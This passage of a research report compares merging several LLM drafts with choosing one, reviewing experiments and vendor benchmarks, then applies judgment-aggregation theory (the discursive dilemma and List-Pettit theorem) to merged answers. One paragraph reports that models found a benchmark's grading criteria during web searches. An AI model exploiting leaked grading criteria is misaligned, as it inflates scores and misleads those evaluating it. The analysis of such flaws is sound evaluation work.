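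The margin over the oracle was small, at 0.8 points in Chinese. The paper cites an estimate that a difference of that size agrees with human preferences about 74% of the time. But the oracle is hard to beat here because it picks drafts using the same measure that scores the results, so it benefits when that measure overrates a draft by accident.

In the other seven languages, the oracle still scored higher than merging, so a good enough chooser could have matched or beaten merging. The reward model fell far short of that standard, and in Korean its picks scored more than 11 points below the best available drafts. Much of merging's advantage over best-of-N in translation therefore comes from this reward model's weakness at choosing drafts.

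Merging did slightly worse than choosing on mathematics. On 250 grade-school problems, choosing was ahead in six of seven languages. The averages were 92.3% for choosing, 91.5% for merging and 93.8% for the oracle. The difference was one problem in English, Russian and Japanese, and seven in Chinese. Both methods scored so close to the oracle that neither had much room to improve on the other, and these problems are too easy to show what merging can do in mathematics. Khairi and colleagues suggest that merging may not suit questions with one right answer, or that the aggregator would need special training for them.

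### How much of a merged answer comes from the drafts?

An aggregator might write its own answer and use little from the drafts. Khairi and colleagues checked for this with a program that finds every stretch of the merged answer that also occurs in a draft. It credits each character to the draft with the longest match, and counts characters with no match as the aggregator's own.

On 50 prompts in each of three languages, most of the text matched a draft:

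| Language | Text matching Aya's drafts (%) | Text matching Command A's drafts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 92.0 | 94.2 |
| English | 85.5 | 93.2 |
| Chinese | 83.8 | 87.9 |

Command A kept most of the wording in the smaller model's drafts and added or changed between 8% and 16% of the characters. These changes could still account for much of the large improvement, since correcting a date or inserting "not" changes only a few characters. Text matching may overstate how much Command A reused, because common phrases can match by coincidence, but it also misses paraphrases, which understates reuse.

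When five different models wrote the drafts, the merged answers drew on all of them. Between 42% and 48% of the merged text matched Command A's drafts, depending on the language. The reward model favored Command A more, picking its draft for 52% to 77% of the prompts.

Command A was also the aggregator, so it could have been favoring its own drafts. Khairi and colleagues tested this by removing those drafts from the pool. Both methods then favored DeepSeek-V3, previously their second choice, and the researchers concluded that the aggregator had no bias towards its own writing. But the reward model's agreement shows only that the two methods share a preference, which might be for quality or for a style.

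They did find a slight position bias, with drafts that came first or second in the prompt contributing the most text. In Arabic, the first two of five drafts from the same model supplied 46% of the merged answer, and the other three together supplied 39%. Shuffling the drafts evens this out on average, but each user's answer still depends a little on which draft happened to come first.

### Trained aggregators often copy one answer

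In mathematics, an aggregator may do little more than choose one of the drafts. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, trained small models to read five draft solutions to a problem and give a final answer. Like AggLM, the models were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. Qi and colleagues then sorted the best model's answers by whether they matched any of the drafts.

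| Test | Correct overall (%) | Correct, copied from a draft (%) | Correct, in no draft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.3 | 87.7 | 5.5 |
| MATH | 79.2 | 75.6 | 3.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 57.5 | 52.5 | 5.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Olympiad problems | 39.8 | 34.9 | 4.9 |

Between 88% and 100% of the correct answers were already in a draft. The last column overstates the aggregator's contribution, because when the researchers read those cases, they found that in most of them a draft had the right answer in a format their program had failed to recognize.

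On MATH, the aggregator returned the right answer about nine times in ten when at least one draft was right. When every draft was wrong, it usually repeated a wrong answer or made up a new one. Its average score over the five tests was 56.1%, compared with 49.7% for a majority vote and 59.7% for the oracle.

These results don't show that aggregators copy in general, because the prompt told the model to choose ("identify one correct answer from the proposed candidates"). "Copied" also refers only to the final answer, so an aggregator that combined two drafts' different routes to 42 would still count as copying. During training, though, the model's written reasoning shrank until it often just repeated the format it had been told to use, so there was little sign of combining. In a further test, the researchers cut off the last tenth of every draft, removing the final answers. The aggregator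 could still produce answers, with some loss of accuracy.

Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, cite this finding as one reason to train a chooser instead. They also argue that a chooser is easier to train, because a program can check every draft in advance and reward the model for picking a correct one, whereas every merged answer is new and needs its own check. That check takes little computation for a number but a lot for a long computer program with many tests.

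Toshniwal and colleagues' chooser and Zhao and colleagues' AggLM were both trained from the small model Qwen3-1.7B, and both read eight drafts by that model. On AIME25, the chooser was right 54.2% of the time and AggLM 50.0%. But majority voting also scored higher in the chooser study, at 52.6% compared with 45.9% in the AggLM study, so the chooser gained only 1.6 points over the vote while AggLM gained 4.1. On another competition, the chooser gained 11 points over the vote. AIME25 has so few problems that these results don't show which approach is better.

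### The selection bottleneck

Maryanskyy's team attributes the dispute between mixture-of-agents and Self-MoA to a "selection bottleneck", meaning that the step that reduces a mixed panel's drafts to one answer limits how useful the panel can be. The threshold at which mixing models starts to help has a simple general form.

Let M be the average quality of a mixed panel's drafts and O the average quality of the best draft in each set, which is what an oracle would return. A chooser's skill, s, is the share of the distance from M to O that it covers. A random choice has s = 0 and a perfect one has s = 1. The expected quality of the chosen answer is then

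$$Q(s) = M + s\,(O - M).$$

Now suppose that the alternative is to draw all the drafts from the best single model, whose average quality is μ_best. Maryanskyy's team assumes that such drafts are so alike that choosing among them gains nothing, so the result is μ_best whatever the chooser's skill. The mixed panel is better when M + s(O − M) is greater than μ_best. Subtracting M and dividing by O − M gives the condition s > s*, where

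$$s^* = \frac{\mu_{\text{best}} - M}{O - M}.$$

Suppose a mixed panel's drafts average 60 points out of 100, its best drafts average 80, and a single model averages 70. For the panel to beat the single model, the chooser's skill must exceed a threshold of (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5. A chooser with a skill of 0.75 returns answers that average 75, so the panel is better than the single model. With a skill of 0.25, the answers average 65, and the single model is better. If the single model averaged 78, the threshold would rise to 0.9 and few choosers would be good enough. In a pilot study with eight tasks, the threshold was about 0.57.

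The formula is sound for choosing a draft, but Maryanskyy's team applies it to merging by assuming that merging has a skill of about zero, because it blends good and bad drafts alike. In the example, a merged answer would then be worth about 60, well below the single model. They did not measure this skill independently, and the value of zero doesn't follow from the formula. A chooser's skill can't exceed 1, because it has to return one of the drafts, but a merger's can. A merged answer worth 85 would have a skill of 1.25, and one worth 50 would have a skill of −0.5. When merged translations beat the oracle in Khairi and colleagues' experiment, their skill was above 1. For merging, then, s describes how good the merged answers were but can't predict it.

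Drafts from the same model can also differ widely in quality. All of the Korean translations came from Command A, but a bad choice among them could lower the score by more than 11 points.

### Forty-two tasks on which choosing won

Maryanskyy's team wrote 42 tasks to test the idea, six in each of seven categories: coding, creative writing, ethics and policy, mathematics and logic, reasoning, science, and summarization. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote one draft per task. Three other models acted as judges: Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and a version of DeepSeek-V3. In the choosing condition, the judges compared the drafts in pairs, and the overall winner became the answer. In the merging condition, Claude Sonnet read the three drafts and merged them into one answer. The team also tried a vote among the three models that had written the drafts, and two other panels.

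The same three judges compared each system's answer with a separate answer from Claude Opus working alone. A tie counted as half a win, so a score of 0.5 means the system and Opus did equally well. The last column gives the verdicts of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GLM-5, which had no part in choosing the drafts.

| System | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini and the weaker Claude Haiku, best draft chosen | 0.929 | 0.726 |
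| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, best draft chosen | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three Opus drafts, best one chosen | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, vote among the three | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, merged | 0.179 | 0.312 |

On every task, the original judges preferred a chosen draft to a merged answer. They also thought the merged answers were much worse than a single Opus answer, which took one model call instead of four.

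The 0.810 is too high, because the judges that picked each winner also graded it. Suppose the three drafting models are equally good, and a single judge has an arbitrary favorite among their styles on each task. On two tasks in three, the favorite is GPT-5.4 or Gemini, and its draft beats the Opus rival. On the rest, the favorite is Opus, which ties with the rival and counts as half a win. The win rate is 2/3 + 1/6, or 0.83, although no answer is better than any other. The effect on the real panel was probably smaller, because its three judges often disagreed.

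The independent judges avoid this problem, and using their verdicts cut the gap between choosing and merging from 0.63 to 0.30. However, they often failed to distinguish between the answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated 77% of its comparisons as ties, and GLM-5 rated 50% as ties. A third independent judge, GPT-4o-mini, returned ties so consistently that the team left it out of the main figures. Choosing therefore had a real advantage in this experiment, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

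The overlap between choosers and graders can't explain why merging did so badly, since nobody had picked the merged answers for their appeal to the judges. Claude Sonnet didn't favor the answers it had merged either, and as a judge gave them a win rate of only 0.234 against Opus.

A more likely explanation is that the wrong model did the merging. Claude Sonnet belongs to a lower tier than Claude Opus, which wrote both one of the drafts and the rival answer. If Sonnet makes an Opus draft worse by rewriting it, the result will lose to Opus even if merging itself does no harm. Having Sonnet answer the 42 tasks alone would test this. If its own answers beat Opus 18% of the time, merging made no difference, and if they won 5%, merging helped a lot. The experiment didn't include this condition, or one in which Opus does the merging.

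Other features of the experiment also limit how far the result generalizes. It used one round of merging, whereas the standard mixture-of-agents has two, and no humans graded the answers. The judges compared answers only with Opus's, so a high win rate for choosing may partly mean that they preferred another model on the panel to Opus. In that case, always asking that model would have been simpler. With six tasks per category, the experiment provides little evidence about any one category, including ethics and policy, where LLM judges are less reliable.

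### What the companies that sell merging report

Three companies that sell access to merged answers have published their own test results, all of which favor merging. None of the tests compared merging with choosing one of the same drafts.

OpenRouter tested its Fusion product on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks from Perplexity that cover ten fields, such as law, medicine and product comparison. Each task has about 39 criteria, roughly half on factual accuracy and the rest on breadth and depth, presentation and citations. Some criteria have negative weights, so dangerous medical advice, for example, lowers the score. A judge model (Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenRouter's tests) marks every criterion three times. All the models tested could search the web.

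Thomas (2026) reported the first results in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion*, published on May 29. Drafts from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, merged by Opus, scored 66.0%, compared with 60.4% for GPT-5.5 alone and 50.3% for Opus alone. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro as a third model gave 65.9%, so the extra drafts did not help overall. They raised the academic research score by 2.4 points but lowered the general knowledge score by 2.7. Gemini alone scored only 43.5%, and Thomas concluded that one model can hold back the others.

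The June version, *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, used newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 merged the drafts each time.

| System on DRACO, June 2026 | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0 |
| Fable 5 alone | 65.3 |
| Two drafts by Opus 4.8, merged | 65.5 |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, merged | 67.6 |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, merged | 68.3 |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, merged | 69.0 |

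The two rows with Fable 5 cover only 93 of the 100 tasks, because its content filters blocked the rest.

Merging Opus 4.8 with itself raised its score by 6.7 points, and replacing one of the two Opus drafts with GPT-5.5's added only 2.1 more. Thomas takes this to mean that much of the benefit comes from the merging step rather than the variety of models. But the merged version also had two rounds of web research and a third call to write the answer. One long attempt with the same budget might have gained as much. Thomas suspects that Opus 4.8 alone would have scored higher if the test had allowed it more searches. Adding a third model, Gemini, raised the score by 0.7 points this time instead of lowering it by 0.1, but neither change is large enough to mean much.

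The May and June results are hard to combine because the models' solo scores changed so much. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 40.6% to 60.3%, and Kimi K2.6 from 27.3% to 53.7%, which makes merging look much less impressive in June. In May, a panel of three cheap models, those two and Gemini 3 Flash, scored almost 22 points more than its best member. In June, the same panel, with a stronger aggregator, scored 4.4 points more than its best member. OpenRouter also discovered that models were finding DRACO's grading criteria during their web searches, and it blocked the relevant sites before running the June tests.

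A rival company, TrustedRouter, tried to reproduce the result. *Surpassing Fable Frontier Performance with Fusion* reports a score of 70.6 for a panel of five models that included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, again with Opus 4.8 as the aggregator. Changing only the aggregator lowered the score to 62.2. If that figure holds up, the choice of aggregator mattered more than any change OpenRouter made to its panels of leading models.

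The third company, LiteLLM, tested agents on 21 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. In its *Model Fusion*, merging solved 14 tasks and one model alone solved nine. The sample is small, so the gap could be due to chance. If merging solved the same nine tasks and five more, two equally good methods would still have all five differences favour merging about once in 32 trials. The evidence would be weaker if the single model solved any task that merging missed.

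Merging should also do well on DRACO because a research report earns marks for every correct point on the list. An aggregator that combines the points from two reports will usually score higher than either, provided it doesn't include their errors too. Combining most of two short stories or two computer programs has no such benefit.

### What could explain the conflict?

The two academic experiments differ in almost every respect.

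| | Khairi and colleagues | Maryanskyy |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Five from one model | Three from different models |
| Aggregator | The drafting model itself, or a much larger one | A tier below the strongest drafting model |
| Chooser | A reward model that scores drafts one at a time | Three judges that compare drafts in pairs |
| Final judge | GPT-4o | The same three judges, later two independent ones |
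| Rival | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A single Claude Opus answer |
| Tasks | 498 prompts in 11 languages, plus translation and school mathematics | 42 tasks in seven categories |

The results seem to conflict partly because the merged answers were compared against different rival models. Merging with Command A won more than half of its comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro in German and Spanish, while merging with Claude Sonnet won 18% of its comparisons with Claude Opus. Because the rivals differ, only the gap between merging and choosing a single draft within each experiment is comparable. Merging still did better than choosing in one experiment and worse in the other.

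The two experiments differ partly because they chose the best single draft in different ways. Khairi and colleagues compared merging with the draft picked by a scorer that made serious mistakes, at least in translation. Maryanskyy's team compared it with the draft picked by three capable models judging the drafts side by side. A better chooser in the first experiment would have narrowed merging's lead. But the choice of draft doesn't explain why merged answers lost to a single Opus answer that hadn't been selected from several drafts.

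The strength of the aggregator may best explain why merging helps in some tests and not in others. Khairi and colleagues found that merging improved with a larger aggregator. The gain was 8.0 points when the aggregator was much larger than the drafting model and 3.8 when the two were the same. TrustedRouter's score fell by eight points with a different aggregator, and in Li and colleagues' tests of Self-MoA, a general-purpose aggregator made a mathematics specialist's drafts worse. Khairi and colleagues' two results are too few to predict a loss when the aggregator is weaker than the drafting model.

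In one case, however, a weak aggregator beat every model whose answers it merged. While preparing training data, Khairi and colleagues had Command A merge five models' answers to geography questions in five languages. On its own, Command A was right only 40.5% of the time, the lowest score of the five, and the best model was right 48.9% of the time. The answers picked by a reward model were right 49.8% of the time. The merged answers were right 58.6% of the time, almost ten points above the best single model. Perhaps recognizing the right fact among five answers is easier than rewriting a long, polished essay without spoiling it. If so, the aggregator needs to be able to handle the particular kind of text, and its general strength is only a rough guide to that. No one has tested this explanation directly.

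The variety of the drafts is a poor explanation, even though drafts from three different models might seem harder to blend than five from the same model. When Khairi and colleagues used answers from five different models to general prompts, merging had a win rate of 65.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 61.0% for choosing the best answer. With five answers from DeepSeek-V3 alone, the rates were 59.0% for merging and 58.9% for choosing. Variety helped merging there, and OpenRouter's mixed panels of leading models also did better than merging drafts from Opus alone, although its panel of cheap models did slightly worse.

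Task type probably matters, since merging did well on translation and research reports but added little on school mathematics. It can't fully explain Maryanskyy's result, though, because choosing won in all seven categories, including summarization, where collecting points from several drafts should help. The length of the drafts may also contribute. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) points out that models get worse at using their input as it grows longer and fills with distracting material, and Qi and colleagues found that their aggregator did worse with 20 drafts. But three drafts are few, and current models can read far more.

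The effect of the judges is the hardest to estimate. GPT-4o may have rewarded merged answers for their length, or for the headings and lists that aggregators often add. The judges in Maryanskyy's experiment used detailed scoring guides, which might have reduced that effect, but they may have been biased against blended text. Human graders could settle this part of the dispute fairly cheaply by reading the merged and chosen answers from both experiments without knowing which was which. Having Claude Opus merge the drafts for the 42 tasks would show how much of the rest of the disagreement was due to Claude Sonnet.

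## Can a merged answer contradict itself when every draft was consistent?

Yes, a merged answer can contradict itself even though every draft was consistent, if the aggregator adopts the majority's view on each point separately. Legal scholars noticed the problem in the 1980s in courts where several judges vote, and philosophers later proved that a broad class of voting rules can't avoid it. A language model doesn't have to count votes, so it can still write a consistent answer, but only by rejecting the majority's view on at least one point or leaving something undecided.

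### Three consistent drafts and one contradictory answer

Suppose a worker discovers that a colleague has been skipping safety checks and asks an AI system whether to report the colleague. The system writes three drafts. All three rely on the principle that the worker should report the colleague if and only if the harm is serious and no milder remedy, such as a private talk, exists. They differ on whether those conditions hold.

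| | Is the harm serious? | Is it true that no milder remedy exists? | Should the worker report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draft 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Draft 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each draft applies the principle correctly. In draft 2, a private talk would be enough, so a report is unnecessary. In draft 3, nothing milder than a report would work, but the harm is too small to justify one.

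A merged answer that followed the majority on each point would contradict itself. It would tell the worker that the harm is serious, that nothing milder will help, that a worker should report whenever both of these are true, and that this worker should not report. This happens because a different pair of drafts forms each majority. Drafts 1 and 2 agree that the harm is serious, drafts 1 and 3 agree that nothing milder will help, and drafts 2 and 3 agree that the worker should not report.

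### From the courts to any group that gives reasons

The problem first drew attention in law. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, describe a defendant who appeals a criminal conviction on two grounds, that the police coerced the confession and that the court selected the jury improperly. Judge A accepts only the first ground, judge B only the second, and judge C neither. If the judges vote on each ground separately, they reject both two to one and the conviction stands. If they vote on the conviction itself, they overturn it two to one. Kornhauser and Sager thought the first result unfair, because two of the three judges believed the trial was defective, though they saw that voting issue by issue might keep the law more orderly.

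The problem can arise with "or" as well as "and", since either ground is enough to overturn the conviction, whereas reporting the colleague requires both conditions. The standard example in later work uses "and". In the version in *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004), a defendant is liable only if there was a contract and the defendant breached it. The three judges' votes match the pattern of the three drafts. The legal literature calls this problem the doctrinal paradox.

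Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, argued that the problem extends beyond legal doctrine to any group that bases its judgments on reasons, such as workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for safety equipment. He renamed it the discursive dilemma, preferring "dilemma" to "paradox" because the group must either follow the majority on every point and risk being irrational, or be rational and overrule a majority on some point.

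The two names now refer to slightly different problems. List (2009) explains in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that the doctrinal paradox is that two ways of voting can give opposite verdicts, while the discursive dilemma is that the majority views, taken together, are inconsistent. Mongin and Dietrich (2010) argue in *Un bilan interprétatif de la théorie de l'agrégation logique* that theorists could have analyzed the first problem without turning it into the second. A merging system that returns only "report" or "don't report" can't contradict itself, but its verdict may depend on an arbitrary choice of method. If the system also gives its reasons, the verdict and reasons it presents may be inconsistent.

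### When can it happen, and how often?

If every draft is consistent, two contradictory claims can't both have a majority. Any two majorities share at least one draft, and that draft would have to contain both claims. But three majorities may have no draft in common, as in the reporting example.

That is the idea behind the general condition in List's review. Majority voting can produce an inconsistent result only if the claims at issue include a *minimally inconsistent* set of three or more. The members of such a set can't all be true together, but removing any one leaves a consistent set. Given the shared principle, "the harm is serious", "no milder remedy exists" and "the worker should not report" form such a set. Almost any argument with two premises and a conclusion contains one. A single yes-or-no question doesn't, and neither do several unrelated ones. The climber and the year of the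 first Everest ascent are logically unrelated, so "John Hunt, in 1952" was wrong but not contradictory.

List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated how often the pattern should occur. There are four consistent views on the reporting question: both conditions hold, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. With three independent drafts, the contradiction arises only when each of the first three views appears once. The drafts can come in six orders, so if all four views are equally likely, the probability is

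$$6 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^3 = \tfrac{6}{64} \approx 9.4\%.$$

If the view that neither condition holds has a probability of only 1% and the others 33% each, the figure rises to 21.6%.

More drafts can make the problem worse. In that second case, the probability is 62% with 11 drafts and 91% with 31. List also shows that the problem can arise even when drafts are moderately accurate. Suppose both conditions really hold and each draft has a 65% chance of being right about each one, independently. Only about 42% of drafts (0.65 × 0.65) will then get both right and recommend a report. As the number of drafts grows, it becomes almost certain that most accept each condition but most reject the conclusion. The same happens for any accuracy between 50% and about 71%, the square root of one half.

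These figures assume that the drafts are independent, and drafts from one model often aren't. If a model nearly always takes the same view of how serious the harm is, the three-way split will be rare. Drafts from different models probably produce it more often, but the actual rate depends on the questions people ask, so List's calculations can't establish it.

### What List and Pettit proved

A different voting rule might seem to be the obvious remedy. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that no rule of a certain kind will work. They place three conditions on the rule. In terms of drafts, these are:

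- **Universal domain.** The rule must work for every possible combination of drafts, as long as each draft is rational.
- **Anonymity.** It must treat the drafts equally, so that swapping draft 1 with draft 3 changes nothing.
- **Systematicity.** The result on each claim must depend only on which drafts accept that claim, and the rule must treat all claims alike. If the same drafts accept two claims, the merged answer must accept both or neither.

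They also require the result to be rational, meaning complete, consistent and deductively closed. A complete result takes a side on every claim at issue, a consistent one never accepts both a claim and its negation, and a deductively closed one accepts any claim at issue that follows from others it accepts. The theorem is that no rule meets all of these requirements when the claims include two independent premises and their conjunction. The reporting example has that form, because "the worker should report" is true exactly when both conditions hold.

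The three drafts show why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the merged answer accepts a claim can depend only on how many drafts support it. Two drafts support each of the claims "the harm is serious", "no milder remedy exists" and "the worker should not report", so the merged answer must accept all three or none.

If the merged answer accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because the first two imply that the worker should report. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that the worker should report, which implies that the harm is serious, a claim it did not accept.

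The argument extends to any larger odd number of drafts. Adding one draft that answers yes to everything and another that answers no to everything adds one to the support for each of the three claims, so their support remains equal. With an even number, the drafts can split equally between reporting and not reporting, and the rule must then accept both verdicts or neither.

The proof doesn't rely on majority voting, so changing the number of votes that a claim needs doesn't help. Giving up anonymity doesn't help much either. As List's review explains, Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees showed that if the other conditions stay in place, the only rules left are dictatorships, which always follow the same draft. According to *Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* (2017), the problem also arises in any logic that extends classical logic, so it affects drafts that discuss what is possible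 or obligatory too. The theorem assumes all-or-nothing judgments, so it doesn't cover averaging numerical ratings of how wrong an act is.

### The ways out and their costs

Groups do reach consistent decisions, so in practice they must give up one of the conditions. One way is to vote on the two premises and let the principle settle the conclusion. In the example, both premises pass, so the merged answer is to report, although two of the three drafts recommend against it.

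A premises-first vote can even impose a conclusion that everyone rejects. List and Pettit give a version of the pay-rise case with three conditions: the danger is serious, the equipment is effective and the workers can bear the loss of pay. Each of three workers rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has majority support, so the vote imposes the sacrifice. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) makes a related point about the standard case, where only a minority draws the final inference. In the reporting example, only draft 1 infers from the two conditions that the worker should report.

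A premises-first rule also requires someone to decide which claims are the premises. That is easy when the drafts state a principle with two conditions, but moral reasoning can also start from the verdict and work back to a condition. A person who is certain that reporting would be wrong may infer that a milder remedy must exist. List and Pettit note that people often disagree about which claims to settle first, and under a premises-first rule that choice can determine the verdict.

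The group can instead vote on the conclusion and ignore the votes on the premises. The merged answer then recommends not reporting, as most drafts do, but it lacks an agreed reason, because most drafts accept that the harm is serious and most accept that nothing milder would work. The answer can say that at least one of these conditions fails, which two drafts support, but it can't say which one without contradicting a majority.

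The two methods also make different mistakes. With three independent drafts that are each right about each condition 65% of the time, the chances of reaching the right verdict are:

| True situation | Right verdict | Premises first | Conclusion first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | Report | 52% | 38% |
| Only one condition holds | Don't report | 80% | 87% |
| Neither condition holds | Don't report | 92% | 96% |

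Voting on the conclusion favors not reporting, because a draft has to accept both conditions before it counts as a vote to report. So the better method depends partly on how often reporting is right and on which mistake does more harm. In 1993 Kornhauser and Sager concluded that neither method is always better, and recommended that judges hold a "metavote", a separate vote on which method to use in each case. The nearest equivalent for an AI system would be an instruction specifying the aggregator's method, so that the method doesn't change from one merge to the next.

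A third way to avoid contradiction is to use one draft whole. If that draft is consistent, the answer is too. This is a version of what List and Pettit call the authority strategy, which they illustrate with a group that gives one member the power to decide. Best-of-N differs from a dictatorship in that it can pick a different draft each time. But the other drafts still have no influence on what the user reads, even where they all contradict the chosen one.

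Picking the draft closest to all the others doesn't settle the reporting case. List describes rules that select the consistent set of judgments with the fewest total disagreements with the members. Draft 1 disagrees with each of the others on two of the three questions, for a total of four disagreements, and Drafts 2 and 3 also have four each. The only other consistent view, that neither condition holds, has five. The three drafts therefore tie, and something else has to break the tie.

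The merging rule can also require more than a simple majority, though this can leave some questions open. If the largest minimally inconsistent set has k claims, requiring each accepted claim to have support from more than (k − 1)/k of the drafts guarantees consistency. Here k is three, so a claim needs support from more than two thirds of the drafts, which means all three when there are three, or at least four when there are five. In the reporting example, only the shared principle passes, so the merged answer would include the general rule for when to report a colleague but no verdict on this one.

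The majority view may not contradict itself if the drafts can be ordered along a single scale. Suppose draft 3 had rejected both conditions. The drafts would then run from most to least alarmed, and the majority would accept that the harm is serious, believe a milder remedy exists and oppose reporting. Those positions are consistent and match draft 2, the middle draft. List and Pettit suggest that discussion might bring a group closer to this pattern, but models that write drafts independently don't discuss them.

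### Does the theorem apply to a language model?

The theorem would apply to an aggregator that counted votes claim by claim, but it doesn't apply to a language model that reads whole drafts, because the model doesn't have to obey systematicity. The model can detect that the two conditions together imply the conclusion and adjust one of them. It can also choose a claim with a better argument over one that more drafts support, which is a large part of the reason for having a model do the merging.

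But the model can't satisfy every majority. There are only four consistent answers to the reporting question that keep the shared principle and take a side on everything:

| Merged answer | Majority view that it overrules |
|---|---|
| The harm is serious, nothing milder would work, report | Don't report |
| The harm is serious, a milder remedy exists, don't report | No milder remedy exists |
| The harm is not serious, nothing milder would work, don't report | The harm is serious |
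| The harm is not serious, a milder remedy exists, don't report | Both of the majority's views on the conditions |

Dropping the principle would overrule all three drafts. The only other option is to leave something undecided.

An aggregator may have a good reason to overrule a majority. If the worker's question mentions that two private talks have already failed, draft 2 is wrong about milder remedies, and the aggregator should recommend a report even though two drafts oppose it. But the worker may never learn of the conflict. The second answer in the table reads as ordinary, sensible advice, and the worker couldn't tell from it that two of the three drafts thought a milder remedy wouldn't work.

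*EmbGen* (2026) describes a method that merges descriptions from a collection of documents into training material, then has a model resolve any contradictions in the merged text. Its prompt requires "definitive choices" and forbids commentary, so the output contains only the resolved explanation. That makes sense when one source got a fact wrong. But if the drafts gave moral advice, the same instruction would turn a real disagreement into a confident verdict. An aggregator could instead write that most of the drafts opposed reporting but for different reasons, and then explain which reason it found convincing.

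### A model can merge inconsistently before it writes any drafts

The same problem may affect the models that write the drafts. A language model learns from text by many authors, and if it picks up the majority view on each sentence separately, its views can be inconsistent even if every author's were consistent. Betz and Richardson (2022) tested this idea in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*. Their example is XLM-Roberta, an earlier language model, which put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw.

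Betz and Richardson used an artificial language in which every sentence compares two of 200 items, like a claim that one tennis player is taller or shorter than another. They simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of the players and wrote texts that expressed it. For each society, they trained a model from scratch on about 100,000 of these texts, using Google's T5 design. They then hid the word for "taller" or "shorter" in a sentence and treated the probability the model gave each word as its degree of belief.

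When most authors had a view they could express, the model's degree of belief in a sentence was close to the share of authors who believed it, but the match was worse when many authors had no view.

To test for consistency, they took sets of three claims that can't all be true, such as "Ana is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Cem" and "Cem is taller than Ana". If x₁ and x₂ are the model's two lowest degrees of belief in the three claims, consistency requires

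$$x_1 + x_2 \leq 1.$$

Degrees of belief of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 pass, because the two lowest add up to 0.9. With 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, the two lowest add up to 1.2, so the model exceeds the limit of 1 by 0.2.

Some models broke the rule in up to one in five of these sets. Models also tended to be less consistent when the authors' combined views were less consistent, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson take this as strong evidence that the models had run into the discursive dilemma. The correlation fits their explanation, but it accounts for only about 29% of the variation between models, so much of the variation could have other causes.

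Their remedy borrows from reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, in which a person adjusts individual beliefs step by step until they support one another. The model's version was a loop of 600 steps:

1. Prompt the model with sentences that it strongly believes, and have it continue the text.
2. Keep well-formed sentences from the texts to which the model gives the highest scores.
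3. Train the model on those sentences, and repeat.

The original texts contained short chains of inference, so the model had learned to write them too. Its continuations sometimes drew a conclusion it had given a low probability, and training on that conclusion raised the probability. In one group of societies, with 15 authors who disagreed a lot, the share of broken rules fell from about 15% to under 4%. Training longer on the authors' own texts brought no comparable improvement.

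The artificial language made the experiment clean but limits what it can show. Betz and Richardson say they don't know how far the inconsistencies of models trained on ordinary language come from the same cause, or whether the loop would reduce them. Their societies also had no true ranking of the players, so the experiment can't show that the more consistent models were more accurate. It tested how models form views in training, and none of the models merged drafts, so it is an open question whether an aggregator would write more consistent answers if it first spelled out what its own claims imply.

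### Contradiction and looser incoherence

A merged answer can contain conflicting claims without contradicting itself. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, defines a response as self-contradictory only if it makes two claims about the same thing that can't both be true under the same conditions, and maintains both. For example, a response contradicts itself if it identifies an artifact as one type of Chinese bronze vessel and gives another type as its final answer. It doesn't if it withdraws one of the claims or presents it as an alternative.

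Merged answers can also be incoherent in a looser sense, when their parts are compatible but don't belong together. Three kinds of mismatch are likely when the parts come from different drafts:

- **Assumptions.** One paragraph advises the worker to give the colleague a first warning, while the next takes for granted that earlier warnings have failed.
- **Scope.** One draft recommends reporting every missed check because it has hospitals in mind, and another recommends a private talk because it has offices in mind. The merged answer keeps both recommendations and drops the settings.
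- **Definitions.** "Serious harm" means a risk of injury in one draft and any breach of company rules in another, and the merged answer uses both meanings.

In this report, *contradiction* refers to the strict sense, and *incoherence* covers both contradictions and these looser mismatches.

The distinction goes back to Kornhauser and Sager. They called a body of law consistent if its rules don't contradict each other, and coherent if it also has "conceptual unity", so that the rules reflect one general view. In their example, three judges with different theories of free speech vote on bans on false advertising, handing out leaflets in public and companies campaigning in referendums. The court upholds the first ban and strikes down the other two. It will decide the same cases the same way next time, so it is consistent in their sense. But no judge voted for that combination, and it may not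 follow from any single theory of free speech. A merged moral answer can have the same flaw if it combines a recommendation from a draft based only on consequences with one from a draft based on the view that promises are binding whatever the consequences.

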